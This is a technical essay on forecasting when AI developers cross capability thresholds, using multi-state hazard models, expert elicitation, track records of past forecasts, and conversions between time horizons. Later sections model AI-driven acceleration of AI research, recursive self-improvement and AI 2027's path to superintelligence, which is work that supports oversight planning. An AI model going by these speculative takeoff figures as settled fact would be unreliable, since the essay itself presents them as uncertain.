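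| 10% chance by | 0.13 years | 0.21 years | 0.34 years | 0.85 years |
| 50% chance by | 0.87 years | 1.39 years | 2.25 years | 2.70 years |
| 90% chance by | 2.88 years | 4.61 years | 7.48 years | 6.37 years |
| Average | 1.25 years | 2.00 years | 3.25 years | 3.25 years |

The worst error is in the first row. Adding the two 10 percent dates gives four months, but the right answer is ten, because a developer would have to get through both steps unusually fast to finish in four. In the 90 percent row, adding the dates gives too long a time, because a developer is unlikely to face very long waits at both levels.

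Subtracting medians is also wrong, and it's an easy mistake with published forecasts, which often list one median date per level. In the example, the median dates for High and Critical are 1.83 years apart. A forecaster who treated this gap as the median time spent at High would get a rate of 0.38 a year, when the true rate is 0.5. The right method is to fit a curve to each step and combine the curves, either with the two-step formula or by drawing thousands of random pairs of waits and adding each pair.

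### Years against probabilities

Grace and colleagues also compared asking for dates with asking for probabilities in an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Half estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being reached. The others estimated the chance of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50 percent point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

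Adamczewski's table of the raw answers shows the same gap before any curve-fitting. The median answer in the first group was 20 years for a 50 percent chance. In the second group, the median answers were 30 percent for 20 years and 50 percent for 40 years. Assuming a constant rate over the first 20 years, the first group's answer implies a rate of 0.035 a year and the second group's implies 0.018.

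Grace and colleagues saw the same effect in their earlier surveys. They don't know which question format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The description of the milestone mattered even more. Respondents asked about "every task" put the 50 percent point at 2047, while those asked about "all occupations" put it at 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

If a factor of two also applied to capability levels, it would be the difference between rates of 0.5 and 0.25 a year, or between a 39 and a 22 percent chance of reaching Critical within a year of reaching High. It may not apply, because these surveys covered decades, while a forecast of the next level covers months.

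There is a hint of a similar inconsistency in shorter-range forecasts, however. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions of METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would pass 8 hours in autumn 2027, but the experts' median forecast for reaching 8 hours was 2030. The superforecasters' median answers were much more consistent, at 3.5 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours in 2028.

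Grace and colleagues gave each participant only one of the two formats, to avoid confusion. With a small panel, it makes more sense to use both, show experts where their answers conflict, and let them decide which answer to change.

### Structured elicitation

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, gets numbers from experts. Its models estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, so the experts estimate quantities such as the number of attackers and the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds. The same method would work for transition rates.

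SaferAI follows the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and makes a private estimate. The experts then see one another's estimates and discuss their reasons. After that, each makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these arithmetically, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus. The discussion is also a good time to check that the experts are forecasting the same event, since one may be forecasting when a threshold is crossed and another when the crossing is declared.

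Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range. For the step from High to Critical, a hypothetical expert might say that the chance of crossing within a year is most likely 40 percent, and almost certainly between 20 and 70 percent. These probabilities convert to a most likely rate of 0.51 a year and a range of 0.22 to 1.20. A computer then draws a rate from that range many thousands of times, runs the multi-state model with each rate, and averages the forecasts.

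Averaging experts' transition rates gives a different forecast from averaging their probabilities. If one expert puts the chance of a transition within a year at 10 percent and another puts it at 70 percent, the average is 40 percent. If both believe the rate is constant, their two-year chances are 19 and 91 percent, which average 55 percent. A single constant rate that gives 40 percent for one year would give 64 percent for two. A panel's averaged forecast can therefore have a falling rate even when every member believes the rate is constant.

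Such wide disagreement is normal. Adamczewski calculates that the middle half of surveyed researchers gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that about half of the variation in its forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A prior built only on the average expert's range would therefore be much too narrow.

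Murray and colleagues also try language models as estimators, after comparing them with human experts, because so few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack. Whoever supplies the numbers, the procedure can't correct an error that the whole panel shares. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, count the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from domain experts among the obstacles to models of this sort. (Calibrated means that events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time.)

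### Forecasts of framework levels

People have already made forecasts of capability levels, and some have come due. The largest set comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. According to Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, it ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. They forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating in four areas by the end of 2025, under the 2023 edition of its framework, which had four levels from Low to Critical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

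| Area | Change in level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | Happened |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to High | 30% | Happened |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Happened |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

The three forecasts that could be scored have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50 percent every time would have scored. Three events are too few to judge any forecaster by, but all the errors are in the same direction.

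The biology forecast is the most useful one here because it concerns a level that still exists. A 30 percent chance over about a year is a rate of 0.36 per year. OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025, less than six months after the survey closed. At that rate, the chance of a declaration so early was about one in six, so the result is mildly surprising but doesn't refute the forecast. Epoch AI read the reasons some respondents gave. Many correctly thought that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, but they didn't expect models to give non-experts much help with known ones, and such help was enough for High.

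The same question on a forecasting site shows how much depends on wording. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) stood at 40 percent with nine forecasters. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Forecasting AI Futures quoted 65 percent for a question with the same wording. A later copy of the Metaculus page shows 10 percent, although OpenAI had been treating its models as High since July. The question referred to a "pre-mitigation score", a term from the framework that OpenAI replaced in April. OpenAI had also applied the High safeguards without definitive evidence that its models had reached that level. By autumn, forecasters were probably predicting how somebody would interpret the question more than what models could do. The survey's organisers resolved it as yes.

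Forecasting AI Futures also quotes a 37 percent probability that Anthropic would announce by the end of 2025 that one of its systems "is ASL-3", months after the company had activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It quotes 7 percent for an ASL-4 announcement, which Anthropic did not make.

The author's own median dates are for when capabilities arrive, not when they are announced. The median is late 2025 for substantially helping novices with known biological weapons (roughly OpenAI's High threshold) and late 2026 for helping experts with novel ones (roughly Critical). OpenAI and Anthropic had both already acted as if their models might have the first capability. It is now late 2026, and OpenAI is still at High in biology. A median date should pass without a crossing half the time, so this is little evidence about the forecaster's accuracy.

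The author lacked good tests of how much models help experts, so he or she based the second date on METR's time horizon, estimating when models would reliably complete tasks that take a person 8 hours. Models have kept up with the looser version of that trend. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reported in July that the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. But METR's tasks are mostly software work, and progress on them hasn't led to a declaration of Critical in biology.

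FutureSearch (2026) gives a roughly 31 percent chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing a machine-learning research threshold before the end of 2027. It made the estimate in October, when the model card for Gemini 4 Argon listed both of Google's critical levels in this area as not reached. Over the remaining fourteen and a half months, a 31 percent chance corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.3 per year. That rate covers crossing and reporting together, so the rate of crossing alone should be higher. FutureSearch also considers Google well short of its alert thresholds, which are lower than the critical levels. A forecaster would have to settle whether the 31 percent refers to an alert threshold or a critical level before using it.

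FutureSearch builds AI systems that make forecasts, and such systems are now very good on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin that was not statistically significant. But Alexander writes that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year ago, and that experts still think they trail the best people. Asking these systems for the transition rate from High to Critical means asking a conditional question, the kind on which they are weakest.

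### How good the forecasters have been

Good forecasters also keep underestimating AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

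Some forecasts were far off. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The score was 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median prediction of between 3 and 3.5 hours for METR's 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026, and METR published a result in that range, 3 hours 6 minutes, while the survey was still open.

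Taken at face value, this means elicited rates are too low and a forecaster should raise them. If events arrive in half the time experts expect, the rate should double. An expert's rate of 0.5 a year from High to Critical would become 1.0, raising the chance of crossing within a year from 39 to 63 percent. A forecaster should instead lower rates based on what company leaders say.

But Todd's misses are closer to one mistake repeated across many forecasts than to a dozen independent pieces of evidence. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. If progress slowed, a forecaster who had doubled every rate would be wrong about all of them.

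Errors also depend on who is forecasting and what they are forecasting. The AI Digest respondents were mostly junior people in AI who expected very fast progress. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and badly underestimated the score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, forecasting 62 percent when the actual score was 82. Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. The biggest surprises came in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. This is a reason to raise the transition rates experts give for cybersecurity or AI research, but a weaker reason to raise those for biology.

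Nobody has enough resolved forecasts of capability levels to calculate the right correction. Sarma and colleagues note the same problem with forecasts of general AI. A forecaster can still run the model twice, once with the experts' rates and once with those rates doubled, and see whether any decision changes. In the invented example where safeguards take thirty weeks to build, a developer newly at High has a 25 percent chance of crossing the next threshold before the safeguards are ready, and doubling the rate raises that chance to 44 percent.

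## Transition rates that change over time

Doubling an expert's rate corrects for a tendency to underestimate AI progress, but the doubled rate is still constant over time. If progress is speeding up, the rate rises during the forecast period. Crossing a threshold in one domain can also raise the rates in others, because better AI researchers could speed up work on everything else.

### A rate that follows the calendar

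When the rate changes with the date, the cumulative hazard takes the place of rt in the one-step formula. Write r(s) for the rate at time s from now. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the area under the rate curve from now until t:

H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds, and the chance of crossing by time t is 1 − exp(−H(t)).

The invented developer at level 1 (High) starts with a transition rate of 0.5 a year to level 2 (Critical). If the rate stays at 0.5, the cumulative hazard over two years is 1. If the rate jumps to 1.0 after the first year, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. If the rate doubles smoothly every year, it is r(s) = 0.5 × 2ˢ after s years, which reaches 1.0 after one year and 2.0 after two. The cumulative hazard is then the area under that curve over the two years, 0.5 × (2² − 1) / ln 2, or about 2.16.

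| Rate from High to Critical | Cumulative hazard over two years | Chance of Critical within one year | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.5 a year | 1.00 | 39.3% | 63.2% |
| Doubles once, after year one | 1.50 | 39.3% | 77.7% |
| Doubles smoothly every year | 2.16 | 51.4% | 88.5% |

Growth in the transition rate matters little over short horizons. For safeguards that take thirty weeks to build, smooth doubling raises the chance of a crossing before they are ready from 25 to 30 percent. Over two years, it raises the chance of a crossing from 63 to 88.5 percent, so a forecaster planning that far ahead has to judge whether progress is accelerating.

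A calendar rate depends on the date, whereas the semi-Markov rates described earlier depend on how long a developer has been at its level. A calendar rate increases by the same amount on the same day for a developer that reached High last week and one that has been there for sixteen months.

If all the transition rates change by the same factor, the forecaster can account for the change by rescaling time. A year at doubled rates is equivalent to two years at the old ones. If both invented rates double after year one, the two-year forecast is therefore the same as the old three-year forecast, and a developer that starts below High has a 55.6 percent chance of reaching Critical, rather than 35.5 percent. If only the rate from High to Critical doubles, the forecaster has to calculate a separate transition matrix for each year and multiply them, which gives 49.7 percent.

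### One domain can speed up another

Transition rates in several domains may rise together if AI research is automated. Anthropic explains in its policy that it tests for this ability because it alone could speed up AI progress until "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". Those threats include both of the policy's levels for chemical and biological weapons.

Suppose the hypothetical developer is at High in both biology and cybersecurity, and moves to Critical in each at a rate of 0.5 a year. Suppose also that it crosses an automated-research threshold at a rate of 0.8 a year, and that crossing it doubles the other two rates.

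| Forecast for two years | Rates unaffected by automated research | Rates double once research is automated |
|---|---|---|
| Critical in biology | 63.2% | 76.3% |
| Critical in both biology and cybersecurity | 40.0% | 58.9% |

The forecaster can't calculate the right-hand column from the biology and cybersecurity records alone, because part of the risk in each domain comes from a threshold crossing in a third. On the day of that crossing, the chance of reaching Critical in biology over the following year rises from under 50 percent to 63 percent, even though no biology test has given a new result.

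This doesn't require a model with every combination of levels. For biology, a forecaster could use three levels and an on/off variable for automated research, which makes six states. The size of the effect is harder to estimate. The doubling in the table is an assumption, and the right factor could easily differ between domains. Cybersecurity is mostly software work, which faster AI research would help directly. Progress in biology also needs laboratory results, so its rate might rise by less.

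A switch is also a crude way to model a gradual change. AI systems help with research before a company crosses any threshold, and that help presumably doesn't jump when the company announces the crossing. Where a forecaster can measure the pace of progress, tying the other rates to that pace makes more sense. Until November 2026, there was very little outside evidence on the pace inside any company.

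### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR did, however, see how unreleased models scored.

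METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

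Scores from unreleased models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise as fast as before. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then do the same.) An outside forecaster normally doesn't have the unreleased models' scores, and so would have been late to notice that progress had sped up.

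METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If that share applies to the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

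Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. During this period or before it, one member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

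If a developer's transition rate rises in proportion to its pace of progress, METR's range implies a range of forecasts. For the invented developer at High, the chance of reaching Critical within a year is 48 percent at 1.3 times the baseline pace, 63 percent at twice the baseline, and 78 percent at three times. The assumption of proportionality is less secure for biology than for cybersecurity, because the estimate comes from well-specified tasks.

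A forecaster should also check which period the original rate came from. OpenAI's 208 days at High in cybersecurity all fell in 2026. If OpenAI has sped up as Anthropic has, the rate of 1.76 a year estimated from those days already includes the acceleration, and doubling the rate would count it twice. An expert's estimate from early 2025 probably doesn't include the acceleration.

### From doubled progress to faster researchers

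The doubled pace may reflect a much larger increase in how fast people at Anthropic can work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that their labour must have sped up roughly tenfold. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps.

A model's ability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve at more than twice the old rate to double the overall pace. In the example from Anthropic's policy, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so doubling the pace means a combined gain of 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If compute still only triples, the algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress has to speed up by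 a factor of perhaps 2.5 to 3, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Better algorithms, in turn, come from researchers and from the computing power they use to run experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model:

speed of algorithmic progress = constant × √(labour × experiment compute).

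With no extra experiment compute, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.

The last step allows for research getting harder. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the required speed-up is maybe tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold from internal models. A tenfold speed-up here is as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day, which is different from having ten times as many staff.

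The conclusion depends heavily on the overall pace and the amount of experiment compute. The table keeps Cotra's equal weights and Anthropic's example, in which compute and algorithms normally contribute equally. It leaves out the final allowance for harder research.

| Overall pace, relative to baseline | Algorithmic pace needed | Labour speed-up, no extra experiment compute | Labour speed-up, experiment compute rising equally |
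|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

METR's own range for the overall pace therefore allows a labour speed-up anywhere from under 3 to 25, before anyone questions the model.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption behind the third column. A company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to below half. The objection is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because experiment compute is a different quantity. But Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, and how much compute the company actually moved isn't public.

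The equal weights matter less. Tadepalli uses a version of the formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With those exponents, tripling algorithmic progress with no extra compute takes 7.4 times as much labour instead of 9. It would matter more if the formula had the wrong functional form. In a Cobb-Douglas model, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. But if researchers can't learn anything until an experiment finishes, no amount of faster thinking would triple the speed of progress, and some of the acceleration must have come from elsewhere.

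More direct evidence supports a large speed-up but does not establish a factor of 10. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, finds that this increase implies a more than twofold researcher speed-up under every model considered, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the modelling.

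METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Both groups had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain for one change of model, but the study was a pilot on a single task with a clear measure of success.

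A few months earlier, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely, and Greenblatt, as Mowshowitz recalls, had expected AI to raise the pace of progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year. Cotra is very probably right that labour has sped up by more than overall progress has. The tenfold figure is much less certain. A forecaster doesn't need it to predict next year's crossings, which depend on the overall pace, but it matters for whether that pace will keep rising. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

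### AI 2027 as a stage model

The best-known attempt to forecast such a compounding process is already close to a multi-state model. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland's accompanying takeoff forecast divides the process into four milestones:

- a *superhuman coder*, which does the coding for AI research better than the best human engineer, quickly and cheaply enough to run in many copies;
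- a *superhuman AI researcher*, which does the same for all of AI research;
- a *superintelligent AI researcher*, which is far better at it than any human;
- *artificial superintelligence*, which is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take if humans did all the research. Their central values are about 4 years, 19 years and 95 years. These are based on judgement, since nobody has observed any of the steps. They then estimated that AI would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 5 at the superhuman coder milestone, and by factors of 25, 250 and 2,000 at the next three. A factor of 5 means that five months' progress takes one month.

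The calendar time for a step is its length at human pace divided by the speed-up. The first step would take almost ten months if the speed-up stayed at 5 and two months if it stayed at 25. Because the speed-up grows during the step, the actual time lies between these two figures. The values in the last column below hold if the speed-up grows by the same factor over each equal slice of the work.

| Step | Years at human pace | Speed-up, start to end | Months with AI |
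|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 |
| Total | 118 | | 10.3 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation draws the durations from wide ranges and gives a median of about a year from the first milestone to the last.

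A step that takes an average of 4 years at human pace has a transition rate of 0.25 a year if the rate is constant. When AI speeds up research fivefold, the rate rises to 1.25 a year, and a 25-fold speedup raises it to 6.25. Unlike in the earlier calendar example, the rate here depends on the state. Crossing each threshold raises the rate of the next transition, so the steps that would take humans the longest become the shortest.

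This makes the speed-ups far more important than the human-pace durations. If the speed-up stayed at 5, the 118 years of work would take almost 24 years instead of ten months. The most obvious criticism is therefore that something other than researchers' speed, most likely compute for experiments, would limit the speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that they had already made a large deduction for this, since their superhuman coders work at thirty times human speed in a great many copies but speed up overall progress only fivefold. That is a fair reply for the first milestone, but it is less reassuring for speed-ups of 250 or 2,000, where no experience shows how large the deduction should be.

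*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, from June 2025, is the most detailed published criticism of the companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. It objected to a curve in which each doubling of METR's time horizon takes less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches infinity on a finite date, and the date barely depends on how capable models are today. The critique also found that the model's treatment of early AI speed-ups fitted the past poorly. Lifland accepted some of the technical points and revised the model, but defended the shape of the curve. He argued that an AI that can do any task a human can has no upper limit to its time horizon, so the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point if such an AI is ever to exist. That argument supports an eventual acceleration, but not any particular date for it.

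In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with the AI Futures Model. It calculates the speed-up from coding labour, experiment compute and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, whereas the earlier forecasts assigned a speed-up to each milestone by hand. In the model, AI automates coding first and then research taste. Progress then explodes if AI's taste improves fast enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find. The new model predicted full automation of coding years later than the old one did, mainly because it predicted smaller speed-ups before that point.

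METR's assessment then suggested faster progress instead. Mowshowitz says a doubled pace in autumn 2026 is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and Cotra thinks that pace naively implies much shorter timelines than the *AI 2027* team has projected. One company's pace over one year is weak evidence for either model's later stages, which are about systems that don't exist yet.

### Why the rates could fall

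Fast progress need not feed on itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, sets out the condition for it to do so, with a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa / σ.

Here, a is how much a small gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later AI research. The fraction χ is how much of that benefit remains after human review, limits on experiments and everything else between an idea and a finished model. The hardening rate σ is how quickly research gets more difficult as ability advances. Each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, and to a smaller one if R is below 1. For example, if a is 0.6, χ is 0.5 and σ is 0.4, then R is 0.75 and the gains shrink.

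The formula does not include the overall pace of research, so in Burtsev's basic model a company could double its pace by spending more on people and compute and still have an R below 1. METR's doubled pace therefore does not by itself show that the acceleration will continue, even if AI caused most of it. A company's R could also be above 1 before the effect is visible in benchmark scores.

An R above 1 can also be temporary. In one version of the model, the current way of building AI has a limit, and research gets harder as ability approaches it. Burtsev sets σ at 2 / (1 − ability), where ability runs from 0 to the limit at 1. If the benefit that gets through, χa, stays at an invented value of 5, R starts at 2.5 and drops below 1 once ability passes 0.6. A new scientific approach could move the limit and start the process again.

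Development cycles also limit the speed of progress, because an improvement can't help with research until it is in a working model. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can double at most once every six months, however much a company spends on research.

Companies can also sustain one another's acceleration. Suppose two labs each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances through published papers, hiring or shared tools. Neither lab would accelerate on its own, but together they would, because the combined R of 1.1 is above 1. A forecaster who fitted a separate model to each company would miss this, just as one who modelled biology and cybersecurity separately would miss a shared effect of automated research.

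Whether R is above 1 in practice is an open question. Forethought, a research organisation, compared how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort has had to grow to keep it improving. It found that the feedback probably outweighs the diminishing returns, so AI that can do all of AI development might produce dramatically better systems within months. It names the fixed amount of computing power as a major obstacle. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

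Some recent gains may also have come from changes that companies can make only once. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that models' time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been moving a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, and they can't keep increasing that share once it is large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Claude Mythos Preview's jump in ability may be temporary if Anthropic used more compute for that model than the trend would predict. METR later found that training compute did not drive the acceleration, which weakens this explanation for the year as a whole, though one model could still have been unusually large. The slowdown expected from the limit on reinforcement learning's share of compute had not appeared in Anthropic's scores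 by October 2026.

If a transition rate falls over time, a forecast that holds it at its starting value will overstate the chance of a transition. If the invented developer's rate from High to Critical starts at 0.5 a year and falls smoothly by half every year, its chance of reaching Critical within two years is 42 percent, compared with 63 percent at a constant rate of 0.5. The cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.5 / ln 2, or about 0.72, so the developer has only a 51 percent chance of ever reaching Critical. With any constant rate above zero, the developer would eventually reach Critical.

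## Converting a forecast from one time horizon to another

Forecasts often cover the wrong period. A survey may give the chance of a crossing by the end of next year, but the developer needs the chance of one within the thirty weeks it takes to build its safeguards. Medical modellers have a standard formula for converting a probability from one period to another. The formula is exact for a single step at a known, constant rate, but it can be wrong by a factor of almost three for the whole path from below High to Critical.

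### The usual formula

If p is the chance of a crossing within the old horizon, then

chance within the new horizon = 1 − (1 − p)^(new horizon / old horizon).

The formula uses the chance of not reaching the next level. In the running invented example, a developer at level 1 (High) has a 39.3 percent chance of reaching level 2 (Critical) within a year, and so a 60.7 percent chance of staying at High. Staying there for two years means going two consecutive years without crossing. The chance of that is 0.607 × 0.607, or 36.8 percent, so the chance of crossing within two years is 63.2 percent. For six months, the forecaster takes the square root of 0.607, which gives a 77.9 percent chance of staying at High and a 22.1 percent chance of crossing.

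Simply multiplying the probability gives results that are too high: 79 percent for two years and 118 percent for three. Dividing it gives 19.7 percent for six months, which is too low. The error is small when the probabilities are small. *Estimating Transition Probabilities from Published Evidence* (Gidwani and Russell, 2020) starts from a 10.8 percent chance that a young child in Milwaukee is newly diagnosed with raised lead levels within a year. The formula gives 2.8 percent for three months, and dividing by four gives 2.7.

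Dividing causes serious errors when the probabilities are larger. Lu and Kuang (2025), in *Prediction of disability levels and research on nursing economic costs*, used a table of how elderly people in China moved between four levels of disability over three years. They divided the probabilities of changing level by three to get yearly figures. Applying those yearly figures for three years would leave about 48 percent of healthy people healthy, but the original table has 34 percent. They noticed a gap of this kind and added a correction.

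As the earlier example of halts showed, the formula also fails when there is more than one way out of the starting state. Gidwani and Russell illustrate this with 124 heart failure patients who were good candidates for a transplant. After three years, 92 had received one, 23 had died and 9 were still candidates. Applying the formula separately to transplants and deaths gives yearly chances of 36.3 and 6.6 percent. Over three years, these chances would result in 85 transplants and 16 deaths, leaving 23 candidates instead of 9.

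Converting the total chance of leaving and then splitting it by outcome works better. Nine of 124 patients remaining after three years is equivalent to 41.7 percent of those present at the start of each year remaining at its end, so 58.3 percent leave each year. There were four transplants for every death. If that ratio held throughout, the yearly chances were 46.6 percent for a transplant and 11.7 percent for death. A forecaster can use the same method for a developer at High that might either reach Critical or halt.

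### When the forecast covers two steps

A developer that starts at level 0 (below High) has a 13.1 percent chance of reaching Critical within a year. The formula converts this to 34.5 percent over three years, but the true figure is 55.6 percent. Converting 55.6 percent over three years to a one-year figure gives 23.7 percent instead of 13.1 percent.

| Horizon | True chance of Critical | Converted from the one-year figure | Converted from the three-year figure |
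|---|---|---|---|
| 30 weeks | 5.2% | 7.8% | 14.4% |
| 1 year | 13.1% | 13.1% | 23.7% |
| 2 years | 35.5% | 24.6% | 41.8% |
| 3 years | 55.6% | 34.5% | 55.6% |
| 5 years | 81.2% | 50.6% | 74.2% |

The errors arise because the two-step curve starts slowly. If the developer hasn't yet reached Critical, its chance of doing so is 13.1 percent in the first year, 25.8 percent in the second, and 31.1 percent in the third. Converting the one-year figure to a three-year one applies 13.1 percent to all three years.

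Multiplying 13.1 percent by three gives 39.4 percent, which is closer to the true value than the formula's result, but only by luck. The same method would give a probability of more than 100 percent at eight years.

How much the error matters depends on who uses the forecast. A developer that converts a three-year forecast to thirty weeks will overestimate the danger by a factor of almost three, and may start its safeguards earlier than necessary. A government that converts a one-year forecast to five years will put the chance of Critical at about one in two, when it is more than four in five.

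Jayasuriya, Elbasha and Chhatwal (2013) warned in *Changing Cycle Lengths in Discrete-Time Markov Models* that the formula is invalid for models with three or more states, although medical modellers used it widely, as they still do. *Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries*, a review of research on tooth decay in children, used it to convert figures from different studies to a common period. The review lists the assumptions, including a constant rate and no memory, and it used the longest period in the studies to keep conversions to a minimum. But decay advances through stages, and a constant rate for each stage doesn't produce a constant rate for passing through two.

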